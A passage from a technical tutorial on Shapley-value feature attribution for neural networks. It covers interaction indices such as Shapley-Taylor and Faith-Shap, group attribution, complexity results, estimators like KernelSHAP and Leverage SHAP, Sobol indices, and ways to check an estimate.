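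The choice of effect can change the sign of a score. In the film review, "but" has a negative pure effect and a positive full effect. Fumagalli and colleagues found that its Shapley value is also positive, so the word's shares of its interactions must outweigh its pure effect. "Acting" also has a negative pure effect, possibly because of a bias in the model, but its Shapley value is less negative. The Shapley values do not show that "but" lowers the score when it appears alone.

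Without interactions, the three effects are equal, so a gap between them suggests interactions. But in the conditional game, dependence between features can also cause a gap. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a model with three useful features and one noise feature, all strongly correlated (0.9). At an input where every feature equalled 1, all four features, including the noise feature, had equally high pure effects because each one's value helped predict the others. Their full effects were small because the remaining three features made up for the missing one.

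### Scores for pairs and larger sets

Most interaction scores are averages of a quantity called the discrete derivative. For features i and j joining a coalition T that contains neither, it is

Δ_{i,j}v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

For two features, the discrete derivative at T is the change from adding both to T minus the changes from adding each separately. For a larger set S, Δ_S v(T) follows the same pattern of alternating signs. When T is empty, it equals the dividend of S.

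An interaction index of order k gives a score to every set of at most k features. The four Shapley axioms extend to these scores. Linearity is unchanged, symmetry means that exchanging interchangeable features does not change a set's score, and every set that contains a null player receives zero. Efficiency requires all the scores, for single features and for larger sets, to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

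For k = 1 these axioms leave only the Shapley value, but for k = 2 they leave many indices. Take the product x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with baseline zero, whose only nonzero dividend is 1 for {1, 2, 3}. By symmetry, each feature gets the same score a and each pair the same score b. Efficiency then gives

3a + 3b = 1

which has infinitely many solutions. One is a = 1/3 and b = 0, which reports the Shapley values and sets every interaction to zero. That rule satisfies all four axioms for every game, so the axioms alone do not even guarantee that an interaction index will report interactions.

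The oldest of the indices in common use is the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens axiomatised in 1999:

I(S) = the sum, over every T that shares no feature with S, of [ |T|! (d − |S| − |T|)! / (d − |S| + 1)! ] × Δ_S v(T)

For the pair {1, 2} in the product, T is either empty or {3}, and both weights are 1/2. The derivative is 0 at the empty coalition and 1 at {3}, so the pair scores 1/2. According to *SHAP-IQ* (2023), this is the only index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null-player axiom and a recursive axiom, and gives single features their Shapley values. Under the recursive axiom, a pair's interaction is the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. In the product, feature 1 has a Shapley value of 1/2 when feature 2 is always present and 0 when it is always absent, so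 the interaction is again 1/2.

The Shapley interaction index violates efficiency. The single features' Shapley values already add up to the total, so adding interaction scores usually makes the sum differ from it. In the three-feature product, the scores up to order two add up to 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 1/2 = 5/2, while the total is 1.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) restores efficiency by correcting the scores of the smaller sets. The resulting scores are called n-Shapley values, where n is the order. At order two, pairs keep their Shapley interaction index, and each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the scores of the pairs that contain it. In the product, this gives 1/3 − (1/2 + 1/2)/2 = −1/6 per feature. Higher orders use further corrections, with coefficients from the Bernoulli numbers, to preserve efficiency.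 The n-Shapley values range from the ordinary Shapley values at n = 1 to the dividends at n = d.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, replace the recursive axiom with efficiency and an interaction distribution axiom. The new axiom concerns games whose only nonzero dividend belongs to one set T. It requires every smaller set inside T to score zero unless it has the maximum size k. All credit for larger interactions therefore goes to the sets of size k. The Shapley-Taylor index of a set smaller than k is its dividend, and for a set of size k it is

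I(S) = (k/d) × the sum, over every T that shares no feature with S, of Δ_S v(T) / C(d − 1, |T|)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. For {1, 2} in the product, only T = {3} contributes, and the score is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Each single feature scores 0.

The axioms determine these numbers. The interaction distribution axiom gives single features zero, symmetry gives the three pairs equal scores, and efficiency makes the pairs add up to 1. The index is also an average over orderings, where a pair gets its discrete derivative at the coalition of features that come before both. For features 1 and 2 in the product, this derivative is 1 only when feature 3 comes first, which happens in a third of the orderings. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out, each ordering gives the right sum by itself, so we can weight the orderings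 unequally and keep efficiency, although symmetry then generally fails.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start instead from the fact that Shapley values are the best additive approximation to a game under certain weights. Their index extends this to order k. It chooses scores e(T) for all sets of at most k features to minimise

the sum over S of μ(S) × [ v(S) − the sum of e(T) over every T inside S ]²

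where μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]. The fit must be exact for the empty coalition and for the coalition of all features, which guarantees efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that these are the only weights, up to a constant factor, for which a best-fit index satisfies all four extended axioms.

For the product, the approximation assigns the value a to each coalition of one feature and 2a + b to each coalition of two, while the true values are all 0. With three features, these six coalitions have equal weights. We substitute b = 1/3 − a and minimise a² + (a + 1/3)², which gives a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

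The next table adds the product of four features, where n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap no longer agree.

| Index of order two | x₁x₂x₃: each feature | Each pair | Sum | x₁x₂x₃x₄: each feature | Each pair | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3 |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1 |
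| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | −1/5 | 3/10 | 1 |

### Why the indices disagree

A plain reading of a single-feature score is the effect of that feature alone. In the product x₁x₂x₃, no feature has an effect alone, so each single-feature score should be 0, and efficiency then makes each pair's score 1/3. But no pair has an effect alone either, so the Shapley-Taylor scores predict 1/3 for three coalitions whose value is 0, with a total squared error of 1/3. Faith-Shap halves this error by giving each single feature a score of −1/6, which partly cancels the pair scores when only two features are present. However, these single-feature scores no longer describe the effect of each feature alone.

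An order-two index has no separate score for the three-way interaction, so each index must misrepresent something. If we drop efficiency, we can keep the plain reading and fit seven of the eight coalitions exactly by setting every score to zero. The only coalition we then get wrong is the complete input, whose prediction the user wanted to explain.

Dhamdhere and colleagues defend the plain reading with the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃. Their index gives each feature 1 and each pair c/3, as one would expect from the formula. If we instead subtract half of the Shapley interaction indices from the Shapley values, as n-Shapley values do, the score of a single feature can become negative for large c, although each feature only ever raises the output. (They print this score as 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 − c/6, so it turns negative when c exceeds 6.)

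Tsai and colleagues reply with an example in which 11 people work on a task. One person achieves nothing alone, but a group S of two or more achieves |S| minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because some pairs cooperate badly. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the formula. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair +0.1, which makes cooperation look helpful. If the penalty is 0.2 per pair, all 11 people together achieve exactly 0 and every Shapley-Taylor score is 0, even though a group of five achieves 3. This objection to Shapley-Taylor is serious if the user wants to know how the model behaves on coalitions of intermediate size, but matters less if single-feature scores only need to describe each feature by itself.

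A majority vote among three features shows that intuition alone does not settle which index to use. Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index gives every pair 0 here, although one vote alone achieves nothing and two votes win. Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/3. But Faith-Shap also gives every pair 0, and each feature 1/3, because the best approximation of order two is additive. A table of interactions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the index and the order.

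On real text, large interactions are often easy to recognise. Dhamdhere and colleagues found negation in the review phrase "won't be disappointed", where an interaction accounted for 0.778 of the total change in a network's sentiment score. Tsai and colleagues report that in a review saying the writer never forgot the film, "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, while the pair scored +0.818. In a random forest for house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential pairs were substitutes, meaning that their interaction had the opposite sign to their separate effects. They suspect that correlation between the features is the cause.

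The number of interaction scores grows quickly with the number of features. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so algorithms for large models search for the few interactions that matter.

### What additive models recover and Shapley plots hide

A generalized additive model of order k is a sum of functions that each use at most k features. The running example has order two. At order two, all the efficient indices above give it the same scores at (1, 1, 1), which are 2, 1 and 0 for the features and 2 for the pair {2, 3}.

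Bordt and von Luxburg prove that, in the marginal game, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap of order k all recover the components of a model of order k exactly. Each index gives a set S its own dividend plus multiples of the dividends of sets with more than k features. In the marginal game, a term of the model changes only when one of its own features joins the coalition, so in a model of order k those larger sets have zero dividends and only the dividend of S remains. Ordinary Shapley values are the case k = 1, and they recover a model without interactions even if the features are dependent.

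In the conditional game, the result requires independent features. When x₂ is correlated with x₁, even f(x) = x₁ gains an artificial interaction, so its conditional Shapley values do not recover the model.

People often plot a feature's Shapley value against the feature's own value for many inputs. In the marginal game, if the model has no interactions, the points lie on the curve of the feature's component. Interactions scatter the points. In the running example, φ₂ = x₂ + x₂x₃, so at x₂ = 1 the Shapley value is 2 or 0, depending on x₃. Since the features are independent, the average height of the points at each x₂ is still the component x₂, but the plot doesn't show which other feature causes the scatter.

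Bordt and von Luxburg show this for the age feature in a classifier that predicts a person's income from the most similar people in its data. The Shapley values scattered widely around a trend. The scatter shrank with n-Shapley values of order two and four, and the points formed a clean curve at order ten, which equals the number of features. They also note that Shapley values depend on the coordinates of the input but not on how the model behaves near that input, so the slope of such a curve need not match the gradient.

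A single set of Shapley values doesn't even show whether a model has interactions. The model 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ has none, but at (1, 1, 1) it has the same Shapley values as the running example, which does have interactions.

*InstaSHAP* proposes a practical test based on this connection. If an additive model trained on the same data cannot match the network, the network's Shapley values should be treated with caution. The table reports three of the paper's comparisons, on predicting hourly bike demand, classifying tree species and classifying bird species. For the bird images, the additive model without interactions treats each image patch as one feature, and the other additive model uses 3 × 3 blocks of patches.

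| Task | Measure | Original network | Additive, no interactions | Additive, with interactions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bike sharing | Normalised squared error | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Tree cover | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For bikes, the main thing missing was an interaction between the hour and whether it was a working day. For trees, altitude and soil type carried overlapping information. *InstaSHAP* interprets the large gap for birds as accuracy that the Shapley explanation loses. This seems too strong, because the gap may partly reflect a poorly chosen additive model, as *InstaSHAP* notes. The gap is still good evidence that one score per patch leaves out much of what the network does.

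Passing the test is not a guarantee either, because *InstaSHAP* proves that some additive models still have interactions in the conditional game when features are correlated. The model f(x) = x₁ above is one of them. An additive model would match it perfectly, but the conditional Shapley values of f would still credit x₂. Two models can also be equally accurate but make different predictions, so training the additive model to reproduce the network's outputs is safer than comparing accuracies.

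The same work proposes training additive models to give Shapley values directly. Training masks random coalitions of features, and each term of the model counts only when all of its features are present. Once the terms match the conditional game, splitting each one equally among its features gives the Shapley values in a single run of the model. These values are accurate only if the additive model has enough interaction terms to represent the network.

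### Attribution to groups

When single features mean little, as pixels do, a user can attribute to groups of features instead. The pure effect of a group G is v(G) − v(∅), the sum of the dividends of all nonempty subsets of G. Its full effect is v(N) − v(N∖G), the sum of the dividends of all subsets of N that contain at least one member of G. In the conditional game, a group's full effect can be large even when each member's own full effect is zero, as with the identical features discussed earlier.

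For a share between these two, the user can add up the members' Shapley values or merge the group into one player and recalculate. As we saw with pixels merged into a patch, the results can differ, but only when three or more features interact. In the product x₁x₂x₃, the Shapley values of features 1 and 2 add up to 2/3. If the two are merged into one player, they share the product equally with feature 3 and get only 1/2. Merging makes sense when the group is the natural unit, such as a word that the network splits into several tokens. It is a poor way to save computation if the user wants the members' total.

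*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu et al., 2025) proves that single-feature scores fail badly on some simple polynomials, while scores for groups can be exact. The paper calls features "correlated" if a term multiplies them together, so the result is about interactions, not statistical correlation. For each coalition S, the error is the absolute difference between the change in the model's output when the features in S are added to an all-zero input and the sum of the scores for features or groups that lie entirely inside S. The total insertion error is the sum of these errors over all coalitions.

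The smallest case of their theorem is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ with all features equal to 1. The best single-feature scores have a total error of 2, for example with 1 for feature 2 and 0 for the others. These scores sum to 1 instead of 0 when feature 2 is alone, and to 1 instead of 2 for the complete input. The total error cannot be lower because the coalitions {1}, {2} and {1, 2} contribute at least 1, since the first two should have no effect while their union should have an effect of 1. A similar combination of the other four nonempty coalitions contributes at least 1 more. If we instead give a score of 1 to each of the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the error is zero for every coalition.

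You et al. find that the minimum total error grows exponentially with the number of features d, but the number of coalitions grows faster. For their polynomials, setting every score to zero keeps the total error to 2 × 2^(d/3) across 2ᵈ coalitions, so the average error per coalition shrinks towards zero. The theorem shows that no single-feature scores are exact, but not that they are far off for a typical coalition.

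Their positive result is that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups for zero error. Each group contains the features multiplied together in one term, so the theorem assumes that we already know the interactions. To find groups in practice, You and colleagues train an attention module that selects the highest-scoring 20% of features for each group. A fixed, pretrained network makes a prediction from each group, and a second module sets the weights for summing these predictions.

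The result is a new model whose output is exactly the sum of its groups' contributions. This makes it easier to explain than the original network, though its predictions can differ. The contributions are not separable, because the choice of groups and their weights depend on the whole input. A group's score can therefore change when only features outside the group change, as the Shapley value of feature 2 did when we changed x₃.

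## Estimating the values on a neural network and checking the estimate

A Shapley value averages over every coalition, so computing it from the formula requires 2ᵈ values of the game, or about a million for 20 features. If a network processes 1,000 inputs a second, one explanation in the baseline game takes about 17 minutes with 20 features and 35 years with 40. The marginal game multiplies these times by the number of reference inputs. Nearly all reported Shapley values for neural networks are therefore estimates.

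### Why there is no general shortcut

Shapley values can sometimes be computed quickly even when evaluating their formula directly is slow. In a linear model, for example, a feature's marginal Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for independent features, computing a model's Shapley values is as hard as computing its average prediction, up to a polynomial amount of extra work.

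One half of the proof uses the efficiency axiom. The Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the average.

For the other half, suppose every feature is 0 or 1 and the input to explain is all ones. We put each feature into the coalition independently with probability q and fill in the rest at random. If feature i normally equals 1 with probability pᵢ, it now equals 1 with probability q + (1 − q)pᵢ, and the features are still independent. The average value of the coalition is therefore the model's average prediction under these new probabilities. It is also a weighted sum of d + 1 unknowns, which are the total values of the coalitions of each size. Calculating it for d + 1 different values of q gives enough linear equations to solve for these totals. To get one feature's Shapley value, we do this for the other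 features twice, once with that feature present and once with it absent.

Average predictions are easy to compute for decision trees and sums of trees, so their Shapley values are easy to compute too when the features are independent. For logistic regression, computing the average probability is #P-hard even if every feature is a fair coin flip, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. A single sigmoid neuron is a logistic regression, so the problem is at least as hard for networks with sigmoid activations. The difficulty comes entirely from the sigmoid that turns the logit into a probability, since the logit of a logistic regression is linear and its Shapley values are easy to compute.

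The baseline game requires no averages, but Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that computing its Shapley values is also hard. Their argument is easiest to follow for decision trees that decide by majority vote. It starts with a logical formula with m clauses, whose variables serve as features, and adds one extra feature. For each clause, one tree votes 1 if the clause holds and the extra feature is 1, and votes 0 otherwise. Another m − 1 trees always vote 0, so the majority vote is 1 only if all m clause trees vote 1. The input to explain is all ones and the baseline is all zeros, so each coalition of the original features is one way of setting the formula's variables. Adding the extra feature to a coalition changes the output from 0 to 1 if that setting satisfies the formula, and otherwise changes nothing. The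 extra feature's Shapley value is therefore positive exactly when the formula has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is a standard NP-hard problem.

A similar argument, about whether a voter in a weighted election can ever change the result, applies to sigmoid networks and recurrent ReLU networks. So we should not expect a fast general test of whether a feature is a null player in a network.

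The choice of game can also affect whether a model's Shapley values are easy to compute. For linear models, trees and sums of trees, Marzouk and colleagues give polynomial-time methods for baseline and marginal values, even when the features depend on each other in certain ways. Conditional values are hard to compute for the same models when the distribution is a list of data rows. Van den Broeck and colleagues had already found conditional values hard to compute for a function that returns one of its features unchanged, because the difficulty there comes from the distribution.

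Exact marginal Shapley values can be computed efficiently for a few kinds of network. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that for binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all −1 or +1, the computation takes polynomial time if the width of the layers has a fixed limit, but stays hard if only the number of layers is limited. The paper also gives a fast parallel method for tensor trains, which are models that multiply a chain of small arrays, one per feature. Most networks in use are wide and have real-valued weights, so neither result applies to them directly.

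All of this concerns exact answers in the worst case. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that people routinely solve large instances of NP-hard problems. For Shapley values, people usually estimate the answer by sampling.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest estimator follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orderings.

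1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start from the empty coalition and add the features in that order, running the network after each one.
3. Credit each feature with the change it made.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

Since every order starts at v(∅) and ends at v(N), M orders take M(d − 1) + 2 values of the game.

In the running example f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), adding feature 2 before feature 3 gives credits of 2, 1 and 2, and adding feature 3 before feature 2 gives 2, 3 and 0. The Shapley values are 2, 2 and 1, so a single order is off by 1 for features 2 and 3. Averaging over random orders reduces the typical error in proportion to the square root of the number of orders, to 0.1 with 100 orders and 0.01 with 10,000.

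Following each order with its reverse gives a much better estimate. Whichever of features 2 and 3 comes later in one order comes earlier in the other, so averaging the two orders splits the interaction equally and gives exactly 2, 2 and 1. This works for any game whose interactions involve at most two features. For the product x₁x₂x₃, averaging an order and its reverse gives 1/2 to each feature at the ends and 0 to the one in the middle, so some noise remains.

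### KernelSHAP

In permutation sampling, each run of the network provides information about two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced with SHAP, uses each run for every feature. It finds the best additive approximation to the game, and under the right weights this gives the Shapley values, as we saw with Faith-Shap.

1. Compute v(∅) and v(N).
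2. Draw coalitions S of between 1 and d − 1 features, with probability proportional to 1 / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)].
3. Run the network to find v(S) for each.
4. Choose φ₁, …, φ_d so that the sum of φᵢ over S is as close as possible to v(S) − v(∅), in squared error over the sampled coalitions, while all d values add up to v(N) − v(∅).

The regression returns the exact Shapley values when it includes every coalition at its proper weight. With only a sample of coalitions, the constraint in the last step still guarantees efficiency, but a null player can receive credit. Take f(x) = x₁x₂ with an unused third feature, all features equal to 1 and baseline zero. Suppose we draw {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, which all have value 0. The regression minimises φ₁² + φ₂² + (φ₁ + φ₃)² subject to φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ = 1. The solution is φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 1/2 and φ₃ = 1/2, whereas the exact Shapley values are 1/2, 1/2 and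 0.

Pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, as *Improving KernelSHAP* proposed, helps here too. Because the Shapley values have a fixed sum, the regression's fit to a pair depends only on v(S) − v(N∖S). If the game has no interactions among more than two features, this difference exactly equals the sum of the Shapley values of the features in S minus the sum for those outside S. In the example just given, the coalitions {1}, {2, 3}, {2} and {1, 3} are enough to give 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

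The same work compared KernelSHAP with a provably unbiased version, whose errors average to zero. In 250 runs on a prediction of a person's income, KernelSHAP had negligible bias and much lower variance, so it was the better choice in practice. Part of the reason is that KernelSHAP subtracts v(∅) from every sampled value before fitting, while the unbiased version subtracts only an average correction at the end. Adding 100 to every output of a model therefore makes the unbiased estimates noisier, even though it leaves the Shapley values unchanged.

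### Choosing better coalitions

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities were a reasonable guess. With ten features, 39% of the coalitions it samples have one feature or nine, and only 7% have five. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) replaced the guess with leverage scores, which measure how much a single data point can influence a regression. Computing them normally requires the whole table, with its 2ᵈ rows, but here the score of a coalition is 1/C(d, |S|). The paper's method, Leverage SHAP, therefore picks a size from 1 to d − 1 with equal probability, picks a random coalition of that size together with its complement, and corrects the regression weights for the new probabilities.

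"Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling" proves that, for d inputs, a number of runs proportional to d log d + d/ε brings the regression's error within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible, with any fixed probability of success. The squared error of the estimated values is then at most εγ times the sum of the squared Shapley values, where γ measures how badly an additive function fits the game. Strong interactions between inputs make γ large, so the guarantee is weak for networks that have them. No fast method is likely to guarantee a small percentage error for every Shapley value, because it could then distinguish zero values from positive ones and so solve the logical formulas above.

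The table shows the median squared error, relative to the squared Shapley values, with ten runs per feature. The library version of KernelSHAP uses pairing and avoids drawing the same coalition twice.

| Data set | Basic KernelSHAP | Library KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California | 0.018 | 0.0021 | 0.0001 |
| Adult | 0.041 | 0.0049 | 0.0010 |
| NHANES | 0.038 | 0.0041 | 0.0023 |
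| Communities | 0.088 | 0.016 | 0.0092 |

Musco and Witter tested only tree ensembles because they needed exact values to compare against. The results should carry over to a network only if its interactions are about as strong as those in the tree ensembles. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP comes from the two refinements in the library version. Pairing alone cut the error by a factor of about four or more.

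Liu and colleagues explain why so many different estimators behave alike. Suppose we have a surrogate h, a simple game whose Shapley values we can compute, such as an additive function or a tree ensemble. We can estimate φᵢ(v) as

φᵢ(h) + the average over sampled S of c(S) × [v(S) − h(S)]

where c(S) is the weight of v(S) in the Shapley formula divided by the probability of drawing S. The surrogate can be wrong, because the second term corrects it. With m samples, the mean squared error is the variance of c(S) × [v(S) − h(S)] divided by m, so it falls if h is closer to v or if we sample more often where they differ. They show that existing estimators have the same leading error for some choice of h. The unbiased version of KernelSHAP corresponds to h = 0, and KernelSHAP's regression supplies a surrogate without anyone choosing one.

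EASE fits a surrogate to a pilot sample of runs and learns which coalitions the surrogate predicts badly. It uses this to set the probabilities for drawing new coalitions, and corrects the surrogate only on data that it didn't use for fitting. Its developers report lower errors than existing estimators for the same number of runs. The error formula holds once the number of runs is somewhat larger than the number of features, so EASE is less attractive when only a few dozen runs are possible.

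### Long texts

A prompt can contain thousands of tokens, and each run of a large language model is expensive. One answer is to attribute to words or sentences instead of tokens. Another is to assume that only a few sets of tokens matter and search for those sets. Kang, Butler and colleagues took this approach in SPEX (2025), which writes the game as a sum of terms of the form

c_T × (−1)^(number of features in T that are present)

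and assumes that most of the coefficients c_T are close to zero. SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, so that the pattern of outputs identifies the sets with large coefficients without a separate test for each set.

We can then read off the Shapley values. Between the empty coalition and the full one, a term changes by −2c_T if T has an odd number of features, and by nothing if the number is even. The features in T are interchangeable and the rest are null players, so each feature in T receives −2c_T/|T| or zero. (Pairing coalitions with their complements works because it cancels exactly the terms that receive zero.)

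ProxySPEX, a successor to SPEX from the same year, fits boosted decision trees to the outputs for random masks and extracts the interactions from the trees. It relies on the fact that interactions among many inputs usually occur alongside interactions among subsets of those inputs, and it reportedly needs about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. With either method, the Shapley values are exact for the fitted approximation, not for the language model. A user can check how closely the two match by comparing the approximation's predictions with the model's outputs on masks not used in the fit.

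### Networks that supply their own values

When a user needs explanations for millions of inputs, even a few hundred runs of the network per input may be too many. We can train a second network to predict the Shapley values of the first, which moves the computation to training, but its predictions need not satisfy any of the axioms. If they don't add up to the right total, we can divide the difference equally among the features, but this also gives credit to null players.

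Chen and colleagues instead designed HarsanyiNet so that the dividends can be read from its hidden units. Each hidden unit depends on a set R of features. If any feature in R is masked, the unit outputs zero, and otherwise it outputs the same value as for the complete input. To achieve this, a unit adds up the outputs of some units in earlier layers, sets the sum to zero if any of those outputs is zero, and applies ReLU. Its set R is the union of those units' sets.

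A unit of this kind has only one nonzero dividend, for R itself, and the network's output is a weighted sum of all the units. The Shapley values therefore follow from a single run:

φᵢ = the sum of (weight × output) / |R| over all units whose R contains i

In the earlier face example, a unit for all three patches that outputs 0.6 and has a weight of 2 adds 1.2 to the score and 0.4 to each patch's Shapley value. An earlier design, ShapNet, gave exact values only if it limited interactions to about four features, and each run took about 2⁴ times as much computation as in an ordinary network.

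HarsanyiNet has no such limit, but it cannot explain an already trained network. Training a HarsanyiNet to imitate that network would give exact values only for the imitation. HarsanyiNet also restricts the user to the baseline game, with the masking values it was designed for.

### Estimating Sobol indices

Sobol indices describe a network over many inputs, and one set of runs can provide estimates of the indices for all the features. The usual estimation method assumes that the features are independent.

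1. Draw two tables, A and B, each with n random inputs as rows and the d features as columns.
2. For each feature i, make a copy of A and replace its column i with column i of B.
3. Run the network on every row of A, B and the d mixed tables, which takes n(d + 2) runs.

In the pick-freeze method, each comparison redraws some features and freezes the others. For 20 features and n = 1,000, it takes 22,000 runs of the network.

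Write aⱼ and bⱼ for row j of the two tables, and aⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the mixed row. Michiel Jansen's estimator of the total index, from 1999, is

Tᵢ = [ the sum over j of (f(aⱼ) − f(aⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾))² ] / [ 2n × Var(f) ]

The two inputs in each comparison can differ only in feature i. Half the average squared difference between their outputs is therefore the variance that remains when we know every other feature, which is the numerator of the total index. In the running example, redrawing x₃ leaves it unchanged half the time and changes the output by 4 the other half. The average squared difference is therefore 8, and half of that is 4, which is the correct numerator.

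A common estimator of the first-order index uses the same runs:

Sᵢ = [ the sum over j of f(bⱼ) × (f(aⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(aⱼ)) ] / [ n × Var(f) ]

Here bⱼ and aⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ share only feature i, so the average product of their outputs exceeds the squared mean by the variance that feature i explains on its own. Jansen's estimates are never negative, but these can be, especially for a feature such as x₃ whose first-order index is zero. They also become noisier if the outputs are far from zero, so subtracting the average output first helps. Both formulas give exactly zero for a feature that the network ignores, because changing it does not change any output.

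We can estimate Shapley effects with a small change to the scheme. We start at aⱼ and replace its features with those of bⱼ one at a time, in a random order. After each replacement, we compute half the squared difference between the current output and f(aⱼ), and credit the replaced feature with the change in this number. On average, the number equals the variance that remains when we know every feature not yet replaced. This is the second of the two variance games discussed earlier, and its Shapley values are the Shapley effects. Each pair of rows takes d + 1 runs of the network. Individual credits vary widely. In the running example, going from (1, 1, 1) to (−1, −1, −1) in the order 1, 2, 3 gives credits of 8, 42 and −32, while the true effects are 4, 3 and 2.

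If the features are dependent, the mixed rows no longer follow the data's distribution, and none of these formulas estimates the variance that remains when we know the other features.

### Sobol indices for one image

In 2021 Fel, Cadène and colleagues applied pick-freeze to a single image, in *Look at the Variance!* They divided the image into a grid of regions and filled the two tables with random masks in place of random inputs. Each mask gives every region a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the region remains visible. The network classifies the masked images, and the total index of each region becomes its score in a heat map. For an 11 by 11 grid and n = 32, this takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs.

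They reported favourable scores on the standard tests of the time, using far less computation than other black-box methods. Those tests used image classifiers in use in 2021, so the comparison is mainly of historical interest.

The variance here measures how the class score varies over masked versions of one image, so the attribution is local. This differs from the variance in the previous section on Sobol indices. Like other shares of variance, the attribution is unsigned, so a region that lowers the class score can look as important as one that raises it. The typical mask hides about half of the image, so the indices describe the network's behaviour on heavily masked images more than on the original.

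CRAFT (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) uses the same estimator but masks concepts, which are recurring patterns in a hidden layer's activations, such as a type of texture. It splits the activations into a small number of concepts, randomly weakens them, rebuilds the activations, runs the remaining layers and computes a total index for each concept. Users who find pixel scores uninformative may prefer concept scores, though these depend on how well the concepts reproduce the activations.

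In *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025) credit each feature with what it adds itself, not with what it inherits from its causes. Like Gao and Zhao, they use a causal graph to separate out each feature's own noise, then measure how much knowing that noise reduces uncertainty about the network's output. If variance measures the uncertainty, the ordinary Sobol decomposition applies, with the noise terms as the independent features. The method treats the hidden layers as a single step from input to output, so it scores input features and not neurons. It also assumes that no unobserved common cause affects the features, which is hard to establish for most data sets.

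### Which axioms survive sampling

The uniqueness theorem is about exact values. For estimates from a finite sample, some of the axioms still hold exactly and others only approximately.

| Estimator | Efficiency | Null player | Symmetry | Linearity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation sampling | exact | exact | approximate | exact if both games use the same orders |
| KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP | exact | approximate | approximate | exact if both games use the same coalitions |
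| Network trained to predict the values | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed | not guaranteed |
| HarsanyiNet, for its own output | exact | exact | exact | exact |

Permutation sampling satisfies efficiency and the null-player axiom because both hold in every order of the features. Symmetry can fail because one of two interchangeable features may come late more often in the sampled orders. KernelSHAP also loses linearity if the user turns on the library's option to penalise nonzero values, which people use to get shorter explanations.

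In the table, we assume that v(S) has no noise. In the marginal game, this requires using the same reference inputs for every coalition. If the software draws new ones for each coalition, v(S) changes slightly even when we add a feature that the network ignores, so permutation sampling gives that feature a small nonzero value.

### Checking an estimate

A sensible first check uses a problem small enough to solve exactly. Merging the features into ten groups leaves 1,024 coalitions, few enough to compute them all and compare the exact values with the estimates for the same groups. A difference that does not shrink with more samples suggests a mistake in the code.

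The next check is the efficiency residual, which is the sum of the attributions minus v(N) − v(∅), with both values taken from separate runs of the network. For permutation sampling and KernelSHAP, it should be zero up to rounding. If it is not, the two calculations may be using different outputs, such as a logit and a probability, or different reference inputs. Another common cause is leaving dropout on, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. With Integrated Gradients, a large residual usually means too few steps along the path. A residual of zero is weak evidence of accuracy, because inaccurate attributions can also have the right sum, as the values 0, 1/2 and 1/2 did in the KernelSHAP example.

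A planted feature is more informative. We add a column of random numbers and wrap the network in a function that discards it. The column's true Shapley value is zero, and adding it does not change the true values of the other features. Under permutation sampling in the baseline or marginal game, a nonzero estimate for the column means that v(S) is noisy, for one of the reasons above. Under KernelSHAP, some noise is normal, and its size over several runs gives a rough idea of which real features we cannot distinguish from zero. The random column has to be independent of the real ones, because a correlated column can have a nonzero true value in the conditional game.

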